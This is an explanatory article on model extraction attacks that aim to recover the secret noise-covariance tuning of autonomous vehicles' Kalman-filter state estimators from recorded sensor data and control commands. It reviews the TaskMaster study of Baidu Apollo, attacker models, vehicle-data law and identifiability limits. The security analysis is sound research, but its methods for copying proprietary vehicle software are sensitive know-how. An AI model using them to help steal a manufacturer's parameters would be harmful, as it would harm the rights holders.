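# Model extraction attacks on autonomous vehicles: recovering a hidden state estimator from control outputs

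## What a vehicle's state estimator does and what there is to steal

A model extraction attack is an attempt to build a working copy of a piece of software by recording its inputs and outputs. Security researchers developed these attacks mainly against machine-learning services that answer queries over the internet, but self-driving vehicles are also a target, though a less obvious one. To follow a planned path, a vehicle needs a running estimate of its position, heading and speed. The software that computes this estimate, the state estimator, contains tuning that some manufacturers keep secret. Someone who records the vehicle's sensor readings and its steering, throttle and brake commands has the estimator's input and indirect evidence of its output.

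Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Play the Imitation Game*, published the first study of whether that is enough to recover the tuning. Their attack, TaskMaster, targeted the estimator in Baidu Apollo, a driving system whose code is open source except for a few modules, including the estimator, that Baidu ships only in compiled form.

### One cycle of the driving stack

A modular driving stack splits driving among programs, each passing its results to the next. *Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion*, by Wan, Yang and colleagues at Baidu (2017), describes the first stage, including its sensors, its equations and the rates at which its parts run.

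The estimator takes data from three sources. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures acceleration and rate of turn, and the system adds up these readings 200 times a second to get position, velocity and orientation. Small errors also add up, so the result drifts. A satellite receiver supplies a position five times a second. An ordinary satellite fix is off by about 10 metres, but corrections from a surveyed ground station reduce the error to centimetres if buildings and trees don't block or reflect the signals. The third source is lidar, a laser scanner. Software matches its scans against a stored map of the road's height and reflectivity to get a position and heading ten times a second. The matching can fail if the road has changed since it was mapped.

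The estimator merges all this into one estimate. A planner lays out a trajectory, a series of reference positions on the map. The controller compares the estimate with the trajectory and sends steering, throttle and brake commands to the actuators. The vehicle moves, the sensors measure the motion, and the cycle repeats.

An error in the estimated position displaces the car. If the estimate is 30 centimetres to the left of the car's true position, the controller will steer the car 30 centimetres to the right of where it should be. In Apollo, the perception module only detects obstacles, and the system relies on localization alone to detect that the car has left its lane (Shen, Won et al., 2020, *Drift with Devil*).

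### The Kalman filter

Apollo's estimator is a Kalman filter, a method that alternates between predicting the next state and correcting the prediction with a measurement. The prediction step is

$$x_k = F\hat{x}_{k-1} + B u_{k-1}, \qquad P_k = F\hat{P}_{k-1}F^{\top} + Q .$$

Here $\hat{x}_{k-1}$ is the corrected state from the previous step, a list of numbers such as position and velocity, and $x_k$ is the predicted state. The matrix $F$ describes how the state evolves by itself (position changes by velocity times the time step). The vector $u_{k-1}$ holds the IMU readings, and $B$ converts them into changes of the state. The covariance matrix $P$ is the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty. Its diagonal holds the variance of each quantity, and the other entries describe how the errors in each pair of quantities vary together. $Q$, the process noise covariance, is the uncertainty that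 each prediction adds.

When a measurement $z_k$ arrives, the update step follows:

$$K_k = P_k H^{\top}\left(H P_k H^{\top} + R\right)^{-1}$$

$$\hat{x}_k = x_k + K_k\,(z_k - Hx_k), \qquad \hat{P}_k = P_k - K_k H P_k .$$

$H$ maps the state to the expected sensor reading. The innovation, $z_k - Hx_k$, is the difference between the actual and expected readings. $R$ is the sensor's noise covariance, and $K_k$, the Kalman gain, is the weight applied to the innovation.

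A one-dimensional case shows what the tuning does. Suppose the predicted position has a variance of 4 square metres and a satellite fix falls 1 metre to the left of it. With $R$ set to 1, the gain is 4/(4+1) = 0.8, and the fix moves the estimate 80 centimetres to the left. With $R$ set to 16, the gain is 4/(4+16) = 0.2, and the same fix moves the estimate 20 centimetres. A larger $Q$ makes $P$ grow faster between fixes, so the next fix counts for more.

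Production filters usually add an outlier test that also depends on $R$. Apollo's filter uses a chi-squared test, according to Shen and colleagues. It squares the innovation, divides it by the expected variance $HP_kH^{\top}+R$, and compares the result with a threshold, usually 3.841. If the result exceeds the threshold, the filter gives the measurement reduced weight or none.

### The error-state variant

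Orientation is difficult to handle with these equations. Navigation software commonly stores it as a quaternion, four numbers whose squares must sum to one, so only three can vary freely. Simply adding a correction breaks this constraint. The error-state Kalman filter (ESKF) avoids the problem by integrating the IMU readings directly into a nominal state and running the Kalman equations on the small error of that state. Linear approximations hold well because the error stays close to zero.

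Apollo's nominal state has 16 values: three for position, three for velocity, four for the orientation quaternion, three for accelerometer bias and three for gyroscope bias. The error state needs only three angles for orientation, so it has 15 values and a 15-by-15 covariance matrix.

The filter uses separate updates for satellite and lidar data, each with its own $H$ and $R$. The satellite update corrects position. Baidu's paper treats the lidar result as one measurement of position and heading, while Zhang and colleagues split it into a position update followed by a heading update. The two forms are equivalent if the equations are linear and the position and heading noise are independent of each other. The split form has four noise covariances: $Q$ for the prediction, $R_G$ for the satellite fix, $R_L^p$ for the lidar position and $R_L^y$ for the lidar heading.

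The filter predicts more often than it updates, making 20 predictions between lidar fixes and 40 between satellite fixes at Baidu's rates. Fixes also arrive late, and sometimes out of order, because matching a scan takes time. Wan and colleagues handle this with a second filter and a buffer of past states. The second filter goes back to the time of the measurement, applies the correction, and replays the stored IMU readings up to the present.

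After each update comes the reset. The filter folds the estimated error into the nominal state and sets the error back to zero. The same step appears in filters for small satellites, for instance in *Pose estimation of CubeSats via sensor fusion and Error-State Extended Kalman Filter* (2024), where the software corrects the orientation quaternion and then clears the orientation error. Since the reference orientation has shifted slightly, the covariance needs a matching adjustment, $\hat{P}_k \leftarrow G\hat{P}_kG^{\top}$. For a 15-value error state,

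$$G = \begin{pmatrix} I_6 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & I_3 - \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\widehat{\delta\theta}\right]_{\times} & 0\\ 0 & 0 & I_6 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $I_n$ is the identity matrix of size $n$, $\widehat{\delta\theta}$ is the estimated orientation error and $[\cdot]_{\times}$ is the matrix form of the cross product. (Zhang and colleagues print $I_9$ in the last block. That gives an 18 by 18 matrix, the right size for a textbook version that also estimates gravity, but too large for the covariance they describe.) The correction is tiny whenever the orientation error is.

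### From estimate to commands

Apollo uses a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller for throttle and brake. Such a controller starts from an error, for example the gap between the desired and the estimated speed, and adds three terms: the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, each times a gain. Zhang (2022), in *Play the Imitation Game*, a master's thesis with the same title as the paper, notes that Apollo's version leaves out the rate of change. Zhang's re-implementation computes the acceleration command as

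$$a_k = K_{pa}\,(v_{\max} - v_k) + K_{ia}\sum_{n=k-N}^{k-1} a_n ,$$

with $v_k$ the estimated speed, $v_{\max}$ the highest speed allowed, and $K_{pa}$ and $K_{ia}$ the gains. The sum runs over the controller's own last $N$ outputs, where a textbook integral term would add up past errors. A second formula of the same shape turns the distance between the estimated position and the nearest point of the trajectory into a position command.

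Apollo computes steering with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). The regulator's designer chooses an objective, typically a weighted sum of squares of the sideways offset from the path, the heading error and the steering effort. The regulator finds the steering that minimizes the objective's total over time, given a linear model of the vehicle's motion. That steering is a set of gains multiplied by the estimated deviations. The gains come from the Riccati equation, a matrix equation that software usually solves by iteration.

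The Stanley controller is a simpler steering rule, named after the car with which a Stanford team won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles. Apollo does not use it for steering, but Zhang's copy does. It sets the steering angle to

$$\delta_k = \theta_e + \arctan\!\left(\frac{k_s\, e}{v_k}\right),$$

where $\theta_e$ is the difference between the path's heading and the estimated heading, $e$ is the sideways distance of the front axle from the path, and $k_s$ is the only parameter to tune. With $k_s$ at 1 per second, an offset of half a metre adds about 2.9 degrees of steering at 10 metres per second and about 5.7 degrees at half that speed.

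The noise covariances $Q$ and $R$ do not appear in any of these formulas. They affect the commands only through the estimate, so any information about them in the commands has first passed through the controller.

### The secret and its size

Zhang and colleagues, using terms from machine learning, describe the target as a function $O$ from inputs to outputs whose internals the attacker cannot read. The attacker collects pairs of inputs and outputs and runs an algorithm that returns a surrogate $\hat{O}$. Under the strictest standard, the extraction succeeds if the surrogate gives the same output as the target on every input. Looser standards require only high fidelity (it matches the target, errors included) or high accuracy (it matches the truth). Model extraction is now commonly listed among threats to vehicles. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone,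 2026) includes it among eight kinds of attack, though it focuses on camera and lidar perception models. Control engineers have long worked on a similar problem called system identification, in which they fit a mathematical model to measured inputs and outputs, normally with the owner's cooperation.

Extracting a neural network means recovering the behaviour of millions of weights or more. A Kalman filter is far smaller, and most of it is public. Joan Solà's tutorial *Quaternion kinematics for the error-state Kalman filter* (2017) gives the ESKF equations, and new derivations continue to appear, such as *Derivations of Error-State Kalman Filter Kinematics for Globally Applicable Aided Inertial Navigation* (2026). The matrices $F$, $B$ and $H$ follow from the physics of motion and from what each sensor measures. The parts left to steal are $Q$ and the three versions of $R$.

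On paper these hold 225 entries for $Q$ and 27 for the three $R$ matrices. Zhang cuts the number to 13. Following Solà, $Q$ has the form

$$Q = \mathrm{diag}\left(0,\; \sigma_{a}^2\Delta t^2 I_3,\; \sigma_{\omega}^2\Delta t^2 I_3,\; \sigma_{ab}^2\Delta t\, I_3,\; \sigma_{\omega b}^2\Delta t\, I_3\right),$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time step and the blocks belong to position, velocity, orientation and the two biases. Only four numbers are unknown: the noise of the accelerometers, the noise of the gyroscopes, and the rate at which the bias of each wanders. For the $R$ matrices Zhang assumes independent errors along each axis, which leaves three diagonal entries apiece, nine in all.

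Thirteen constants can describe a textbook filter but probably not Apollo's, if the shipped software follows Baidu's own paper. The filter in that paper, by Wan and colleagues, recomputes most of $R$ for every measurement. It computes the horizontal part of the lidar covariance from the spread of the match between scan and map, as a full two-by-two matrix that allows correlated errors, and keeps only the altitude and heading entries constant. The satellite covariance comes from the residuals of the satellite observations at that moment. Much of the design work in such a filter goes into the rules that produce $R$, and a surrogate with a constant $R$, like TaskMaster's, can at best find a good average.

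### What the tuning is worth

Zhang and colleagues argue that these numbers are valuable by comparing Apollo's filter, which has an error of 0.054 metres, with two academic filters, which have errors of 1.17 and 1.91 metres. One academic filter follows Solà's tutorial, and the other comes from ETH Zürich and was designed for drones. Zhang and colleagues credit all three figures to Baidu's paper, but it contains only the first, which is the root-mean-square horizontal error over 48 kilometres of ordinary roads. The other two come from Shen and colleagues, who tuned both academic filters by the same procedure and ran them on a single Apollo recording of 257 seconds. It is unclear which filter had which error, because Shen and colleagues give the two figures in one order when describing their set-up and in the opposite order in their results.

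The comparison is between Baidu's result on Baidu's roads and an outside team's tuning of general robotics software on one short drive. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to "better parameter tuning by professional AV engineers" and to design features that the academic filters lack, such as a special update for when the car stands still. Nobody has measured how much of the gap, a metre or more, is due to tuning alone.

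The evidence for how much work tuning the filter takes is weaker. One author of the Baidu paper told Zhang and colleagues that a specialized team needs more than six months to do it, and that Baidu's leadership had decided to keep current and future versions closed. Unnamed industrial partners described years of work and called the parameters their project's top intellectual property. All of these sources have an interest in the matter, but Baidu's conduct is consistent with their statements. It published most of Apollo's code but withheld this module, and Zhang and colleagues failed to read the parameters from the program file.

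Stolen tuning is useful to a competitor only if it works in another car. Zhang and colleagues ran Apollo's filter on one recording from a Korean research vehicle with the same model of lidar and found an error of 0.074 metres, close to what Baidu reports for its own fleet. This suggests that the tuning can transfer, but the test covered only a single drive with similar sensors. $R$ describes particular instruments, so a competitor with different ones would have to tune it again.

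### Kalman-type filters in current vehicles

The best count of how common these filters are is old and covers only research papers. Shen and colleagues reviewed the papers on multi-sensor localization at three leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019 and found that 14 of 18 used Kalman-type filters. Of the other four, two used graph optimization, one a particle filter and one a neural network. The firmest evidence from actual vehicles concerns Baidu, which reported running its filter across a large test fleet in 2017 and, according to Shen and colleagues, had it in a system that was carrying taxi passengers in China by 2020.

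Research has since moved some way towards alternatives such as graph methods, which estimate a whole stretch of the trajectory at once, while a filter keeps only the latest state. *GNSS/Multi-Sensor Fusion Using Continuous-Time Factor Graph Optimization for Robust Localization* (2023) reports that such a method kept working in dense parts of German cities where a classic fusion method failed. The 2026 derivations suggest that error-state filters remain in use for inertial navigation, and Gupta and Passerone's 2026 reference architecture for vehicle vision still has a separate layer for motion estimation. Neither work includes data on what manufacturers install, and the share of vehicles on the road in 2026 that localize with a Kalman-type filter is uncertain.

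It is even less certain for vehicles that drive with an end-to-end neural network, a single model trained to turn sensor data into a trajectory or commands. Such a vehicle may have no separate estimator, and therefore no $Q$ or $R$ to recover. Or it may keep a conventional filter and feed its estimate to the network as one input among many. $Q$ and $R$ would then be much harder to recover, because the attacker would need a substitute model of the whole network instead of a PID loop and a steering rule.

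## Who the attacker is and what they can observe

Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker is a rival manufacturer that wants to use a competitor's tuning in its own cars. The rival could break into the vehicle's computer and read the parameters there, but the researchers thought this unlikely to work, because manufacturers pay for reports of security flaws and patch them quickly, and the files that hold the filter would probably have their own protection. The three attackers they consider instead only watch and record.

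The full-access attacker (AS1 in the study) has bought, rented or borrowed the car and taps the links between its control units to read both the estimator's inputs and its output. The command-only attacker (AS2) is also in the car but cannot see the estimator's output, so has to work from the controller's commands. The follower (AS3) drives behind the target in another car with a satellite receiver, a lidar and a camera, and infers both the inputs and the commands from how the target moves.

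| | Full-access attacker | Command-only attacker | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator's inputs | IMU readings, satellite fixes, lidar position and heading | The same, from the car's sensors or the attacker's own | Inferred from outside |
| Estimator's output | The state, but not its covariance $P$ | Hidden | Hidden |
| Commands | Not needed | Steering, throttle and brake | Inferred from the car's motion |
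| Noise added in the experiments | None | None described | Random noise on inputs and commands |
| Must already know | The filter's structure | The filter's structure, a workable controller, the planned trajectory | The same as the command-only attacker |

A command-only attacker who uses a backpack lidar and a phone's IMU would have to deal with measurement noise and timing errors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they describe adding noise only for the follower. Their results for the command-only attacker therefore apply to an attacker who reads the car's own sensors perfectly.

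### What the attackers must already know

All three attackers know how the filter works and lack only its noise covariances. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote and compare it with attacks on neural networks, where the attacker also has to know the architecture. Textbooks give the standard equations but not a manufacturer's outlier test, its treatment of late measurements or its rules for recomputing $R$. The researchers learned the rough order of steps in Apollo's filter by studying the compiled file for five weeks, and someone who follows another manufacturer's car may have no such file.

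The full-access attacker also needs a link to tap. Zhang and colleagues put the taps on the wires between control units, but in the driving system they describe, a single on-board computer receives the sensor data and runs the controller. If the estimator also runs on that computer, its output passes between programs rather than over a wire, so the attacker still has to get into the software.

Lidar raises a different problem for the command-only attacker because the estimator's input is the position and heading from map matching, not the laser scan. Zhang and colleagues include this position and heading in the command-only attacker's data but mention only sensor readings as the source. An attacker with only the scans would need a map and matching software as good as the target's, and any difference from the target's results would add error to the surrogate's input.

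In Zhang's thesis, the attacker reads sensor data from the controller area network (CAN) bus, a shared line on which a car's control units exchange short messages. A classic CAN bus carries at most one megabit per second, far too little for a stream of lidar scans, so the attacker would have to get the lidar data from somewhere else.

### The follower and the inertial sensor

Nobody in another car can read the target's IMU. The follower has to infer acceleration and turn rate from motion, and the arithmetic is unfavourable. Acceleration is roughly the second difference of position,

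$$a_k \approx \frac{p_{k+1} - 2p_k + p_{k-1}}{\Delta t^2},$$

where $p_k$ is the target's position at step $k$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps. If each position has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the acceleration has an error of $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma/\Delta t^2$. Suppose the follower locates the target ten times a second to within 5 centimetres. The error is then about 12 metres per second squared, which is more than the acceleration of gravity. With positions a second apart the error falls to about 0.12, but the result is an average over two seconds, in which an IMU like Baidu's delivers 400 readings.

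Even a perfect record of the target's motion would not give the attacker the estimator's exact inputs. The IMU's readings also contain the sensor's noise and bias, and without these the data may no longer determine $Q$. The target's satellite receiver has its own errors too, which a receiver in the car behind will not reproduce exactly.

The follower in the experiments has a much easier task. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to recorded sensor readings, so their follower gets a noisy copy of the target's own IMU signal at its full rate. They draw the noise from an exponential, gamma or Rayleigh distribution, with a mean of 0.05 to 0.1 for the inputs and 0.5 to 1 for the commands.

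The noise settings are the same for every input, whatever its unit. An error of 0.1 metres is modest when measuring a car's position from outside. An error of 0.1 radians per second, if the turn rate is in those units, is as large as the turn rate of a car taking a bend of 200 metres' radius at 72 kilometres per hour. All three distributions also produce only positive values, so the noise shifts every reading in the same direction, whereas measurement errors usually fall on both sides of the true value. It is hard to say whether the simulated follower has better or worse data than a real follower would on any single input, but a real follower would not have the IMU signal at all.

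### The planned path

The position command and the Stanley steering rule both depend on where the car is relative to the planned trajectory. An attacker who trains a surrogate on commands therefore needs the trajectory the target was following when it issued them.

Zhang and colleagues do not say how either attacker obtains it. The closest description is in the thesis, where the command-only attacker lets the car "drive through a planned path". This suggests that the attacker chooses the route. The thesis has no equivalent for the follower.

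The attacker would need the planner's reference positions to within centimetres, and can't get them from the route alone because the planner computes them inside the car and takes obstacles into account. Suppose the target's estimate puts the car 10 centimetres to the left of its planned line, so the car steers right, but the attacker has assumed a line 10 centimetres too far to the left. A surrogate with perfect covariances would place the car exactly on the assumed line and predict no correction. Training would then change $Q$ and $R$ to reduce an error that came from the assumed line.

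The follower could use the path the target actually drove as a substitute. That path already includes the deviations caused by the estimator's errors, and those deviations are the evidence the follower is looking for.

### What counts as a command

Zhang and colleagues describe the observable commands as steering, throttle and brake, but their training procedure compares position, heading (yaw) and acceleration. They say the vehicle derives its throttle and brake commands from the position and acceleration values. An attacker who recorded the pedal commands would have to reverse this step, which requires a model of how the car responds to each pedal at each speed. Steering would need a similar conversion, and the study includes neither.

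The position component is particularly doubtful. Its formula starts from the distance to the path, which should be a few metres at most. But to explain why they weight this component much more heavily in training than the other two, Zhang and colleagues give position values of around 300,000, compared with about 100 for heading and 10 for acceleration. A value that large looks like a map coordinate in metres. If the training data did contain map coordinates, the simulated command-only attacker received something close to the estimator's own position output, which no steering or pedal signal contains.

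The recordings come from a mapping vehicle with a human driver, so the commands did not come from a self-driving car. Zhang and colleagues ran the recorded sensor data through the target filter on a workstation. The only controllers they describe are a PID controller and a Stanley controller, both of which they wrote themselves. They appear to have used the same controllers with both the target and the surrogate.

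One test in the thesis bears on the claim that the attacker needs to know nothing about the target's controller. It varies the starting values of the surrogate controller's gains. The relative error of the recovered covariances was about 0.01 with the original values, which came from public code, and nearly 17 when one gain was in a range that was too high. Zhang concludes that the attacker needs a functional controller but not an identical one. The test supports the first part better than the second, because the original values may have been the target's own. An attacker outside the laboratory would not know the covariances, so they would have to find workable gains without being able to compute this error.

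### Watching and querying

Most work on model extraction assumes a different kind of access. In RAND's short guide *Model Extraction*, the attacker systematically queries a deployed model and trains a copy on the answers. Without a query limit, an attacker can collect thousands of input-output pairs from a language model. RAND rates the difficulty as low to moderate, and somewhat higher for models with complex outputs such as control policies.

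An attacker who can send queries can choose the ones that reveal the most. Zhang's thesis cites earlier work by Tramèr and colleagues, who selected new data points in each round of an attack to learn as much as possible from the answers. With a Kalman filter, an attacker who could feed in a satellite fix 1 metre to the left of the filter's prediction, and see the estimate move 80 centimetres, would have measured a gain of 0.8 directly. An attacker who only observes has to wait until the sensors happen to disagree. One who controls the car can influence the inputs by choosing roads, speeds and weather, but cannot set individual readings.

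Watching a car has the advantage of leaving no trace with the manufacturer. The operator of an online model can log and count every query and look for unusual patterns, but recording a car on an ordinary drive involves no queries, and following one requires no connection to it.

Apollo is a special case because Baidu distributes the compiled estimator with the rest of the code. Anyone can run it on any real or invented recording, as often as they like, without Baidu seeing. Zhang and colleagues generated the target's outputs this way, but from ordinary recordings rather than inputs designed to expose the tuning. An attacker who wanted Apollo's parameters would have little reason to follow a car. The three attackers are more relevant to manufacturers that don't release even the compiled file.

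Research on drones has used even closer access. In *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature*, Kim, Narendran and colleagues (2024) trained neural-network copies of the estimator in PX4, an open-source flight controller, to mislead the drone rather than to recover its tuning. They recorded all 2,020 of the estimator's variables just before each measurement update. Most were settings that never changed. To find which variables mattered, they altered them and checked whether the output changed, which requires being able to run the estimator at will. They treat these queries as optional and report tests on real drones that did not use them.

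Kim and colleagues call their target opaque because the attacker does not know its internal logic. But the inputs they kept include the noise variances of the satellite position and velocity, which play the role of $R$ and are hidden from the attacker in the attack on Apollo. Their attacker also sees the predicted state before each correction, which even the full-access attacker in a car does not necessarily get. A good copy made under these conditions is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could learn from a car's sensor readings and commands.

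### What an owner or renter can read

An ordinary owner can get some of the necessary data. The CAN standard does not include encryption, as Zhang notes, although a manufacturer can add its own. Outsiders have learned to interpret the messages of some production cars. A 2021 course at the University of Tartu on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, listed guides for adapting the software to new cars, including Toyota models, and material on replaying recorded drives. Access to the messages of ordinary cars with driver assistance is little evidence of access to those of a robotaxi, which its operator owns and maintains. A passenger could carry sensors on board but would have no right to connect anything to the vehicle.

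An attacker might also observe data that leave the car. The survey *Privacy of Autonomous Vehicles* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2022) classes the theft of model parameters as a risk to "proprietary privacy" and associates it mainly with connected-vehicle networks and cloud servers. A supplier or service partner with access to those systems might see the inputs and outputs of a whole fleet. Zhang and colleagues do not consider this kind of attacker.

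In the European Union, owners and renters have had a legal claim to some of their vehicle's data since 12 September 2025, when the Data Act, a regulation on access to data from connected products, began to apply. The European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025) divides vehicle data into three classes. Users can claim raw data, which come straight from a sensor or control, and pre-processed data, which have been filtered or calibrated, for example, but still describe the same physical quantity. They can also claim the metadata needed to interpret both. They cannot claim inferred or derived data, which are new information that the manufacturer has produced through additional investment, typically with complex proprietary algorithms.

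| What the attacks need | Treatment in the Commission's guidance |
|---|---|
| Turn rate and acceleration | In scope |
| Satellite position | In scope, including corrected positions |
| Lidar scans | In scope as raw point clouds |
| Position from matching lidar to a map | Not mentioned; matching satellite data to a map is in scope |
| Estimator's output | Unclear |
| Planned trajectory | Probably out of scope, like route planning and trajectory predictions |
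| Steering, throttle and brake commands | Driving-assistance commands out of scope; steering-wheel angle, throttle position, brake pressure and raw CAN messages in scope |

The estimator's output is the most important uncertain case, because a right to it would give an owner much of what the full-access attacker has. The Act's preamble excludes information that software derives "by means of sensor fusion", which fairly describes what a Kalman filter does. The European Commission reads this exclusion narrowly, so that fusion takes data out of scope only if it leads to entirely new insights, such as the detection of an object. A quantity such as position, speed or acceleration stays in scope however complex the processing. On that reading, an estimated position looks more like pre-processed data than derived data. A manufacturer could reply that the exclusion is meant to protect proprietary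 algorithms such as its estimator.

The car industry has taken a more restrictive position. PFA, the French industry body, issued its *Data Act interpretation guide* (2025) eight months before the Commission's guidance. The guide gives engine speed and the speed on the dashboard as examples of pre-processed data, and refers to simple arithmetic on raw data. It also says that neither industry nor standards documents define inferred or derived data. The Commission's view does not settle the matter, since only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

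The Commission also treats commands unevenly. It excludes the instructions that a lane-keeping or cruise-control system issues but includes raw CAN messages, and according to Zhang, the commands travel on the CAN bus. Even if a manufacturer withheld those messages, the user could still claim the resulting steering-wheel angle and brake pressure.

A right to a type of data does not guarantee a recording good enough for extraction, because the surrogate needs every IMU reading, with accurate times. The Act covers data that the manufacturer has or can obtain without disproportionate effort, but not data that the car processes internally and deletes at once. High-rate IMU readings could easily be among the deleted data, and the Commission only encourages manufacturers to consider making accelerometer data retrievable. The manufacturer can also choose to provide access through a remote server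 instead of the car. The user is entitled to data of the same quality as the manufacturer has, but if the server stores only one acceleration value per second, the manufacturer may have nothing more to share.

Access to the data may also lag behind the law. The law firm Garrigues, citing a 2023 German study, says contractual and technical barriers to vehicle data are still the norm in the industry. The Act also restricts using the data to develop a competing product, so a rival manufacturer that obtained recordings lawfully could still break the law by training a surrogate on them.

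## What inputs and commands can reveal in theory

Even a perfect recording may not contain enough information to recover the tuning. A parameter is identifiable if enough data would rule out every value but one. If several choices of $Q$ and $R$ produce the same estimates, no training method can tell them apart. An attacker who sees only the commands also can't distinguish between combinations of estimator and controller that produce the same commands.

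### The scale of Q and R

Suppose someone multiplies $Q$, $R$ and the filter's initial covariance by the same positive number $c$. The predicted covariance becomes $cP$, and $c$ cancels from the gain:

$$K = cPH^{\top}\left(cHPH^{\top} + cR\right)^{-1} = PH^{\top}\left(HPH^{\top} + R\right)^{-1}.$$

The corrected covariance becomes $c\hat{P}$, so the same cancellation happens at the next step, and all the gains and estimates stay the same. The reset in an error-state filter preserves this scaling because it only multiplies the covariance by $G$ on the left and $G^\top$ on the right. An attacker who sees the estimates but not $P$ can therefore learn at most the ratios between the covariances.

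Take a filter with a single state and $F = H = 1$, for instance a position along a road. Its gain settles at the value that satisfies

$$\frac{K^2}{1-K} = \frac{Q}{R}.$$

With $Q = 1$ and $R = 2$, the predicted variance settles at 2 and the gain at 2/(2+2) = 0.5. With $Q = 10$ and $R = 20$, the predicted variance settles at 20 and the gain at 20/(20+20), also 0.5. A surrogate with the larger values would therefore be a perfect copy of a target with the smaller ones, even though each of its parameters is ten times too large. Zhang and colleagues report parameter errors, but a large error does not necessarily mean a bad copy. Their version of the filter has 13 constants, and an attacker can recover at most 12 independent ratios between them from the estimates.

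An attacker who knows the initial covariance can infer the scale from the first few gains after start-up. Suppose both filters in the example start with a corrected variance of 1. The first has a gain of 0.5 from the beginning, while the second starts at 0.35, then rises to 0.46 and 0.49. After a few fixes the difference is too small to be useful, so a recording that begins in the middle of a drive would not help.

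An outlier test reveals more. In steady state, the variance of the innovation is 2+2 = 4 in the first filter and 20+20 = 40 in the second. A fix 5 metres from the prediction scores 5²/4 = 6.25 in the first filter, which is above the usual threshold of 3.841, so the filter discounts or ignores the fix. In the second filter the same fix scores 5²/40 = 0.625, and the estimate moves 2.5 metres. One such fix is enough to tell the two filters apart, if the attacker knows how the test works. When the covariances match the real noise, about one fix in 20 exceeds the threshold, so the attacker would not have to wait long.

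An attacker may also be able to recover the covariances' scale in Apollo, if the shipped filter recomputes the satellite covariance for each fix, as the filter in Baidu's paper does. An attacker who could repeat that calculation would know one covariance in absolute units and could calculate the others from the ratios.

### Different matrices, same estimates

In some filters even the ratios are not identifiable. Lee, Ahmed and Russell (2026), in *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification*, proved this for a filter that tracks position and velocity, assumes roughly constant velocity, and receives only position measurements. They take $F$ and $R$ as known. For any small enough symmetric matrix $\Omega$, they define

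$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & \Omega \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q' = Q + E - FEF^{\top}, \qquad P_0' = P_0 + E .$$

A filter with $Q'$ and $P_0'$ has the same gains, innovations and state estimates as one with $Q$ and $P_0$, but its covariance is larger by $E$ at every step. $E$ adds only to the uncertainty about velocity, which the position sensor doesn't measure, and $Q'$ cancels the effect of this extra uncertainty on position before the next measurement.

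With one axis and a time step of 1, a pair of such matrices is

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the second filter starts with 0.5 more velocity variance. Counting the unknowns gives a consistent picture. $Q$ has three distinct entries here and $R$ has one, but the steady gain consists of only two numbers, one for position and one for velocity. The two missing numbers are the overall scale and the size of $\Omega$.

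The outlier test does not help distinguish the two filters in this case, because $HE = 0$ and the innovation variance is the same in both. Missed fixes do not help either, since the extra covariance stays equal to $E$ through any number of predictions. A velocity sensor would make the filters distinguishable.

Zhang's surrogate restricts $Q$ to diagonal matrices, which leaves only one member of the family, but that member may not be the target's matrix. If the target used the matrix $Q'$ above, the surrogate could converge to $Q$ and match every estimate while still having the wrong process noise.

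In experiments by Lee and colleagues, two adaptive filters had similar position errors, but one computed its covariance much more accurately. One filter had a freely chosen $Q$, and the other derived $Q$ from a physical model of random acceleration. On recorded drone flights with 10 centimetres of added measurement noise, the position error was 8.43 centimetres for the free version and 8.30 for the physical version. The researchers also divided the squared state error by the covariance each filter computed, which should give an average of 6 for a state of six values. The average was 15.55 for the free version and 6.60 for the physical version, so the free version's covariance was much too small. Non-identifiability may not be the only cause, because the proof covers only constant matrices and a neural network varied the matrices in both filters.

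### Finding the noise from measurements alone

Control engineers have studied since the 1970s whether $Q$ and $R$ can be estimated from sensor measurements. In that work the two matrices describe the real noise in the system, but an attacker tries to recover the values the manufacturer put into the filter, which may be different. For example, engineers often raise $Q$ above the real process noise to compensate for an imperfect motion model.

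If the manufacturer set $Q$ and $R$ to match the real noise, an attacker could estimate them from sensor readings without recording any output of the target. Because the readings are in metres, the attacker could also recover the absolute scale. If the manufacturer chose other values, the attacker can recover them only from the estimates or the commands, because the readings don't reflect that choice.

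The classic condition comes from Mehra, whose method uses correlations between successive innovations. According to Lee and colleagues, it requires that the dynamics and the structure of $Q$ be known, and that $Q$ have fewer unknown entries than the number of states times the number of measurements. For a three-axis model of position and velocity with position measurements, the limit is 6 × 3 = 18, which an unrestricted $Q$ exceeds with 21 distinct entries. For a 15-value error state with three position measurements, the limit is 45. An unrestricted $Q$ exceeds this too, with 120 distinct entries, but Zhang's version has only four unknowns.

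Lee and colleagues also proved that all three unknowns per axis can be recovered in a model with these parameters: the rate $\gamma$ at which velocity decays, the intensity $\sigma^2$ of random accelerations, and the measurement variance $r$. The proof uses the differences between successive position measurements. Dividing their covariance three steps apart by their covariance two steps apart gives $\rho = e^{-\gamma\Delta t}$, and therefore $\gamma$. Subtracting $\rho$ times the previous difference from each difference leaves a series whose covariance two steps apart equals $\rho r$, which gives $r$. The variance of that series then gives $\sigma^2$. All three parameters must be constant, and the theorem does not establish how much data an accurate answer requires.

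This problem is harder for the follower because it lacks the target's IMU readings. The accelerations that drive the target's filter are then unknown inputs, and removing their influence from the data also removes information about the noise. *Identifiability Analysis of Noise Covariances for LTI Stochastic Systems with Unknown Inputs* (Kong, Sukkarieh and colleagues, 2022) examines a method that combines successive measurements so that the state and the unknown input both cancel. In one example, with two states, three sensors and one unknown input, $Q$ is a single number and $R$ is a 3-by-3 matrix. The data give only five independent equations for the ten entries, so the method cannot find both. It cannot find $R$ even if $Q$ is known, but it can find $Q$ if $R$ is known. In 500 simulated runs of 1,000 data points, the estimates of $Q$ scattered around the true value.

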